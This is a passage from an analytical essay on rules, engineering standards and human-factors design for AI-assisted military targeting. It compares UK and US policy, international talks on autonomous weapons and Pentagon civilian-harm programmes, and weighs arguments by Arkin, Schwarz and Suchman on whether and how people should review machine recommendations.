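The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, JSP 936, published in November 2024, is clearer about its scope. It applies to AI across British defence, so it covers an AI targeting program whether or not the program counts as a weapon. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires the means of understanding to be "an explicit part of system design". This principle sets a better design duty than the American interface clauses do because it covers the output as well as the machine's status. If the output is "arms store", an operator hardly understands it without knowing that the label is 26 months old. But the word "appropriate" causes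 the same difficulty here as in the directive, and the ministry judges its own compliance.

Engineers work more directly from technical standards, which bind a manufacturer when a contract cites them. MIL-STD-1472, the main American standard for human engineering, has detailed rules on matters such as text legibility, control layout and alarm design. But it can't list every fact that a particular operator needs, so a manufacturer that leaves the date off a record probably doesn't breach it, even though printing the date in tiny grey type may.

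A companion standard, MIL-STD-46855, addresses that problem through the design process. For critical tasks, engineers must list the information the operator needs and compare it with the information she gets. If "who uses this building now" is on the first list but not the second, they have found the fault before anyone builds the screen. If they list only "target coordinates" as needed, they will complete the analysis without finding the fault. The contract should therefore specify which morally relevant facts the first list must include.

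Neither standard appears in the main text of Directive 3000.09. The only military standard it names is MIL-STD-882E, on system safety, which is less suitable for decision support. Under this standard, how thoroughly engineers must examine software depends on how bad the worst accident would be and how much control the software has. Software that only informs a person's decision is generally rated as having less control than software that acts alone, so the standard requires less analysis of it, even if a mistake could kill people.

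Human review of software makes sense if the reviewer is likely to catch its mistakes. In experiments, people followed from 8% to 65% of wrong advice. A designer shouldn't assume that human review makes software safer until a trial has measured how many of its mistakes the reviewers catch.

### International commitments

International texts on military AI are broader but weaker. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (September 2025) covers military AI generally, including decision-support software, but it is expert advice that does not bind governments.

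The Dutch and South Korean governments started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States, supported the declaration of the 2024 summit in Seoul, which called for the relevant personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace what AI systems produce. The next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, issued *Pathways to Action*. According to Reuters, its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and call for risk assessments, robust testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and China did not endorse it.

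Support from 35 countries can still matter if they put the principles into their contracts, but nothing obliges them to. "Robust testing" also has no agreed meaning, so a manufacturer could test whether its software crashes without testing whether reviewers notice its mistakes.

The most important negotiations take place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be legally binding. A 2025 draft of those elements called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

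The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that the convention has 128 members. Any one of them can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus.

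The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Nakamitsu is right that the experts' task is now more definite. But the new mandate doesn't settle what "judgement and control" would require of an interface, and the states that most need to agree can block a strict definition.

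Even a strict treaty might not help the operators of decision-support systems, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons. If a person approves each name on a target list, however quickly, the weapon then used would probably be outside the treaty.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Binding? | Systems covered | Design duty | Test | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Inside the Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems; targeting software disputed | Allow appropriate human judgement | Realistic trials, no pass mark | Internal; some reviews can be waived |
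| Article 36 | On members of the Protocol | New weapons, means and methods of warfare; decision support disputed | None stated | Legal review, method left to each state | No outside inspector |
| JSP 936 | Inside the UK Ministry of Defence | AI across British defence | Build in ways to understand outputs | No general pass mark for human review | Internal approval |
| Human-engineering standards | If a contract cites them | Whatever the contract covers | Legible displays, analysis of what operators need to know | Trials with users | The customer can reject the product |
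| *Responsible by Design* (2025) | No | Military AI | Build in compliance from the start | No pass mark | None |
| *Pathways to Action* (2026) | No | Military AI | Keep people responsible | "Robust", with no measure | None |
| Possible UN instrument | Undecided | Autonomous weapons | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Under negotiation |

None of these texts sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch. An army can write one into a contract without waiting for a treaty or a new directive, and refuse to pay for software that fails to meet it. The weakness of this approach is that the army can also choose to leave the requirement out.

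### When the safeguards lose their staff

A rule also needs people to carry it out. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which set out 133 actions under 11 objectives to be finished by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the plan and published the results on 13 May 2026 (DoD OIG, 2026).

By February 2025 the Pentagon had hired specialists, set up a centre for civilian protection and almost finished a shared data platform on civilian harm. It had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, but it had not fully met any of them by the deadline.

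Some of the delay came from ordinary bad management. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and some actions had to wait for others that were late. The steering committee didn't assign an office to lead each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began.

In February 2025, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They stopped funding the data platform, which had been due to start work that October, and the steering committee stopped meeting. One regional or functional command had largely given up its specialists and their duties by March 2025.

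These losses matter to designers because a screen can show who lives near a target only if somebody has collected the information, and the platform might have shown which kinds of mistake reviewers keep missing. The inspector general's review doesn't examine the Minab strike, but it helps explain why so few people were left to ask about the building.

The review concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. It recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The under secretary for policy did not agree that a plan was needed, and the recommendation remained unresolved.

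At a hearing two days later, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leaders that they were breaking the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll replied that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm and that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the civilian protection centre.

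Congress had already put the centre and the civilian-harm policy into law, and the department still lost the people who were supposed to make them work, so a statute on autonomous weapons may not be enough either. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that the backlash might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

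## Can a person judge in time, and should a person judge at all?

A rule that requires human judgement can be followed only if somebody has time to exercise it. The crew of a warship under attack may not have that time. In a targeting headquarters, the time available depends largely on how many people the army employs and how many targets it wants to hit.

### How long is there to decide?

De Greef and Leveringhaus describe a frigate that detects an anti-ship missile at the horizon, about 30 km away. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, it arrives in 100 seconds:

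30,000 / 300 = 100

The crew have less time than that to decide, because their own missile takes time to reach the attacker. Suppose they want to destroy it 10 km from the ship with an interceptor that flies at 600 metres per second. The interceptor takes about 17 seconds to get there. The attacker covers 5 km in that time, so the crew must fire when it is 15 km away, which leaves them 50 seconds to decide.

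If the interceptor misses, the last defence is a rapid-fire gun. Suppose it opens fire at 1,500 metres, when the missile is five seconds from the ship. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a perfectly attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. That alone would use up a tenth of the remaining time. According to de Greef and Leveringhaus, both armed forces and human rights groups accept that such defences can work fully autonomously.

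The reported pace on the first day in Iran was 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. War on the Rocks presents this as the time for each decision, but reviewers can take longer if several work at once or if some targets were examined beforehand. If each target needs a 30-minute review, 1,000 targets need 500 person-hours. Finishing in 24 hours would take about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts.

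Staff can also do much of this work before a war begins. *US Reveals Epic Fury* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack on Iran followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. Airwars notes that in its 2024 campaign in Lebanon, Israel announced 1,600 targets hit in the first 24 hours, after which the number dropped to 280, as one would expect if a prepared list was running out. The journalist Katrina Manson, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, says that the first day's total in Iran need not be due to AI. The 86-second figure therefore measures the workload, not how long anybody spent reviewing a target.

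Preparing targets early is risky because a barracks may have become a school by the time of the strike. Suppose staff have already reviewed 900 of the 1,000 targets and need five minutes to recheck each one, while the other 100 are new and need 30 minutes each. The rechecks take 75 hours and the new reviews 50, so five to six people would have to work round the clock to finish in a day. An army that can coordinate 1,000 strikes in a day can probably find that many reviewers. But extra reviewers don't help if a single commander has to approve every strike personally. The commander would have 86 seconds for each and would depend on the reviewers' summaries.

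Some plans call for much faster decisions. Vision of Humanity describes an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If each needed a 30-minute review, 500 people would have to be reviewing at all times. Not every tactical decision is a strike, but at this pace there is no time to review those that are unless people have already done most of the judging.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that "the final decision is always made by a human" (reported in Harding, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026). He may well be right, but the remark leaves out what that person knew and how long they had to decide. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as still unclear.

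### Judging in advance

People can also make the moral decision before the situation arises. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control. An officer exercises it when she chooses where a weapon may operate, when it is active and what kinds of object it may attack. In real-time control, somebody decides during the event or shortly before it, for example when an officer looks at a particular target and approves or refuses the strike.

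Cummings thinks the most meaningful control over offensive weapons is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. One of her examples is a failure of real-time control. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague directing the fighters didn't know. The pilots could have held fire, but they had little time to decide and didn't know about the clearance either.

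Officers who plan a strike on a building usually have days to do it and can ask lawyers and analysts. But in Cummings's other example, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the planners had time and still chose the wrong building. Prior control gives people time to find out the facts, but doesn't ensure that they will.

Whether prior control can replace real-time control depends on how long the facts stay true and whether the weapon can detect when they have changed. Ship defence does well on both. An officer can set a rule that the gun fires only at objects approaching at missile speed a few metres above the water. No airliner flies like that. Iran Air 655 was above 12,000 feet and climbing, so this rule would have spared it. The officer can also switch the gun off near a port. If she insisted on approving each shot, her crew might die before she could decide.

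The rule does have to be narrow, since the Patriot's rules took friendly aircraft for missiles and its ten-second veto window didn't save them.

In a town, the facts change much faster. Suppose an officer has established that a street is empty of civilians, and that in each following hour there is a 5% chance that somebody enters it. After nine hours, which is as long as a Harpy can circle, the chance that her judgement still holds is:

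0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

The chance that a civilian has entered the street is therefore 37%. In a patch of sea where the hourly chance is 0.1%, the chance after nine hours is less than 1%.

The weapon may also be unable to detect the change. Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a figure in a second-storey window who could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. Van Diggelen and colleagues similarly suggest that armies could allow armed land robots on open battlefields and ban them in towns.

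For strikes in towns, prior control can limit what an operator has to judge, but someone should look again just before the attack. There is usually time for this because buildings don't move. It is harder when the target is a person, such as a commander about to leave a house for an unknown destination. An army can at least decide in advance what to do when a fresh check is impossible, and if the target isn't about to kill anyone, the default should be not to attack.

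Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that real-time oversight, such as this last look, often makes a person a failsafe for a machine, which is dull and takes a lot of time. They see some use for software that only recognises morally sensitive situations and hands them to a person. Such software would save time, but it would need the relevant facts as much as a person does.

### Arkin's case against the operator

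The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks people are the weaker part of the system. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claims that robots could eventually follow the law in war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would then die, though he doesn't claim that robots will behave perfectly.

A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It could have better sensors than a soldier and combine more information before shooting, and it could report crimes committed by soldiers fighting alongside it. Arkin also thinks that it could avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency to reject information that doesn't fit one's expectations. Investigators suspected that this happened on the Vincennes.

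His main evidence about people is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that everyone should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

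The survey is good evidence about frightened and angry people on patrol, but weak evidence about an officer reading files in a headquarters. She is unlikely to hit anyone, and her typical mistakes are missing a fact, hurrying or deferring to the software. If she misses a fact because her database is outdated, a machine using the same database will miss it too. Arkin's point about self-protection supports remote control as much as autonomy, since a drone pilot is in no danger either. A machine that is not subject to stress can still make the kind of error attributed to scenario fulfilment, as the Patriot did when it classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

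De Greef and Leveringhaus replied in 2015 that Arkin was right about stress but drew the wrong conclusion. People can handle new situations by reasoning from basic principles, and they recognise patterns in behaviour that computers miss. De Greef and Leveringhaus doubted that a machine of that time could interpret the complex behaviour that marks a hostile act. But they considered computers better at large calculations and consistent patterns, so they recommended a partnership that uses the strengths of both.

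The part of this reply about machines is dated. By 2026, planners were using the language model Claude inside Maven to sort information and help decide on targets and priorities, according to Georgia Tech (2026). This is much closer to interpreting a situation than anything de Greef and Leveringhaus had in mind, though it doesn't show that the software does it well. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. But those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they measure object recognition, not the ability to judge whether an attack is lawful.

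Even prominent opponents of autonomous weapons expect machines to improve. According to a guest on Science Friday, Dario Amodei of Anthropic doesn't object to such weapons in principle and has offered to help develop them with later models. If the only reason to keep operators is that machines are unreliable, that reason weakens as the machines improve.

Cummings thinks that if autonomous targeting one day proves better than human targeting, armies will be obliged to use it. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, quoted in Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War*, likewise hold that consistent behaviour at a specified level of performance is what matters morally.

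Proving that a machine is better is the hard part. Cummings sets a very high standard for this proof, and writes that engineers don't yet know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something it has never seen. One program could recognise a school bus on the road but not in unusual positions, such as on its side, and many objects on a battlefield are in unusual positions. She proposes strict certification of autonomous weapons and an end to manufacturers' legal protection. Both proposals also make sense for decision-support software.

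### Reasons that do not depend on bad machines

At least three reasons for human judgement would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than people: accountability, dignity and the power to refuse.

Accountability doesn't necessarily require a person to review every strike. Researchers at RUSI argue that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes even when nobody explicitly chose the target. Arkin defines an autonomous robot as one that engages a target "after having been tasked to do so", so somebody must have tasked it. That person can answer for the result if she knew enough about the weapon and where she sent it. Accountability therefore requires an informed person somewhere in the process, but she may have made her judgement hours before the strike.

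The argument from dignity is that it wrongs people to kill them through a process in which nobody considers them as people. *Robots and Respect* assesses whether respect is a ground for objecting to autonomous weapons. Ramos makes the related point that computers see only pixels and statistical patterns, not a child or a rifle. An obvious objection is that artillery often kills people this way too. A gunner can consider the people he hits, but he often knows nothing about them. And if a machine would kill five civilians where people would kill ten, the five survivors' claim to live is stronger than anyone's interest in being killed by a human decision. Dignity seems a good reason to prefer a person when the expected harm is similar. It is also a reason to object to a 20-second review in which the reviewer checks only that the target is a man, since the target gets hardly more consideration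 than he would from a robot.

The power to refuse is the strongest of the three. A person can decline to kill even when the law permits it. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz takes up Leveringhaus's point that people can pity an enemy and show mercy. A person may also refuse for strategic reasons. According to War on the Rocks, in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. It gives the example of a commander whose death would be proportionate but would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks. A machine that applied the law perfectly would establish only that this strike was lawful, not whether to carry it out.

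Arkin could reply that the same freedom allows soldiers to take revenge. It does, but an army can allow mercy without allowing revenge by requiring both the operator's approval and the software's clearance for an attack. The operator could always refuse, for any reason, but if the software warned about civilians, she couldn't attack a building unless a second officer checked it. Some lawful targets would escape, and the process would be too slow for a ship under fire. For planned strikes, though, it would combine human mercy with the restraint Arkin wants from machines.

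### Can an interface preserve moral agency?

Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks that people in such systems gradually lose the capacity to judge. In the account of responsibility she uses, people are responsible for a decision only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely results, and reach the decision through their own reasoning. She thinks AI targeting interferes with this in three ways.

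The first is cognitive. People dealing with computers tend to reason quickly and automatically, suppressing doubt and ignoring missing evidence. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help. But AI systems need frequent updates, so an operator may never form a reliable picture of how her system behaves.

The second is a lack of knowledge. Schwarz cites studies in which the vision systems of self-driving cars detected pedestrians with darker skin less reliably. An operator who knows a commander's prejudices can challenge his order, but she can't see a similar bias inside a program. This is a serious problem, although testers can measure a program's error rate for different groups and show it on the screen, which they could hardly do for a commander.

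The third is time. Machines work faster than people can think, and software that predicts and recommends creates a sense of urgency that encourages people to act instead of deliberating. A designer could counter some of this by showing the operator what would happen if they waited, for example "depot unlikely to move before Thursday". That wouldn't help if the army's own schedule required an answer within a minute.

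Schwarz regards interfaces as patches over a gap between human and machine reasoning, and concludes that nobody can guarantee the conditions for moral agency. This is literally true but not very informative, because nobody could guarantee them with paper maps in Belgrade in 1999 either. It is more useful to ask how much design can help. Results vary widely across experiments in which people receive wrong advice, which suggests that circumstances matter a great deal, and at Minab an ordinary note on the screen could apparently have supplied the missing fact. Schwarz's doubts apply best to opaque systems that act in seconds. She still sees meaningful human control as a useful legal minimum and a way to resist the idea that full autonomy is inevitable.

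Lucy Suchman studied how people use machines at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto and later at Lancaster University. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, she distinguishes between whether a weapon hits the chosen target and whether that target was legitimate, since "accuracy" can mean either. Making a weapon better at hitting its target does not make the target more likely to be legitimate.

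She illustrates this with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015:

| People killed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "High value" targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other identified civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| "Other" | 2,565 | 76.8% |

Every missile might have landed exactly where its crew aimed, and we still wouldn't know whether three-quarters of the dead were lawful targets.

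Suchman doubts that more data can fix this, because the categories may be wrong. An early version of Maven learned from 150,000 images to recognise 38 kinds of object, one of them an "ISIS pickup truck". In a lecture described in UT Austin School of Information's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026), she argued that a camera can show that something is a truck, but "ISIS" isn't a property of the truck. She also cites an account by a researcher who served with a special operations task force in Iraq, where targeting mainly confirmed the unit's preference for raids.

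This criticism identifies a weakness in design for responsibility. A good display can show that an "arms store" label is 26 months old, and even how the army defines a militant. But if that definition is too broad, every file will fit it, and an operator who objects to one target has to object to the policy behind all of them. Suchman (2023) calls for a different kind of situational awareness that recognises the role of ignorance. A screen that shows what is unknown would be a small step in that direction, but her larger aim is a public debate about demilitarisation.

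### When good design becomes cover

An army could also use a well-designed screen to make bad practice look respectable. After every mistaken strike, it could point to the screen's provenance marks, its trained reviewers and its test results, while continuing to approve far too many targets. Suchman thinks claims of accuracy already make drone strikes look respectable, and in her lecture she warned that AI could serve as cover for campaigns of annihilation.

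The worry is reasonable because the people who build safeguards rarely control how an army uses them. In The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, a scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer writes that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. A hesitant parliament may even accept a faster campaign because operators have a better screen.

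A War on the Rocks commentary argues that such problems are reasons to redesign human review rather than abandon it. It calls on allied governments to agree which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate these systems, and to keep AI auditable. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They couldn't have done so if software had nominated the target through a process nobody could trace. The commentary concedes that redesigned review would probably require governments to trust the technology more than they are comfortable with now. It also warns of a "triage trap", in which the software decides which options a commander sees, so a review that starts with the software's shortlist comes too late.

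Improving a screen is worthwhile even if an army might boast about it, because the people in a mislabelled house are safer if the reviewer can see that someone lives there. The army should also publish how long reviews take, how many proposed targets reviewers reject, and how often commanders overrule them, so that outsiders can judge the practice. It could release these totals months later without revealing its targets. If its own trials showed that reviewers need 30 minutes to notice a school, and its records showed that they had only two minutes, the commanders who set that pace could no longer use the good design as a defence, because it would be evidence against them.
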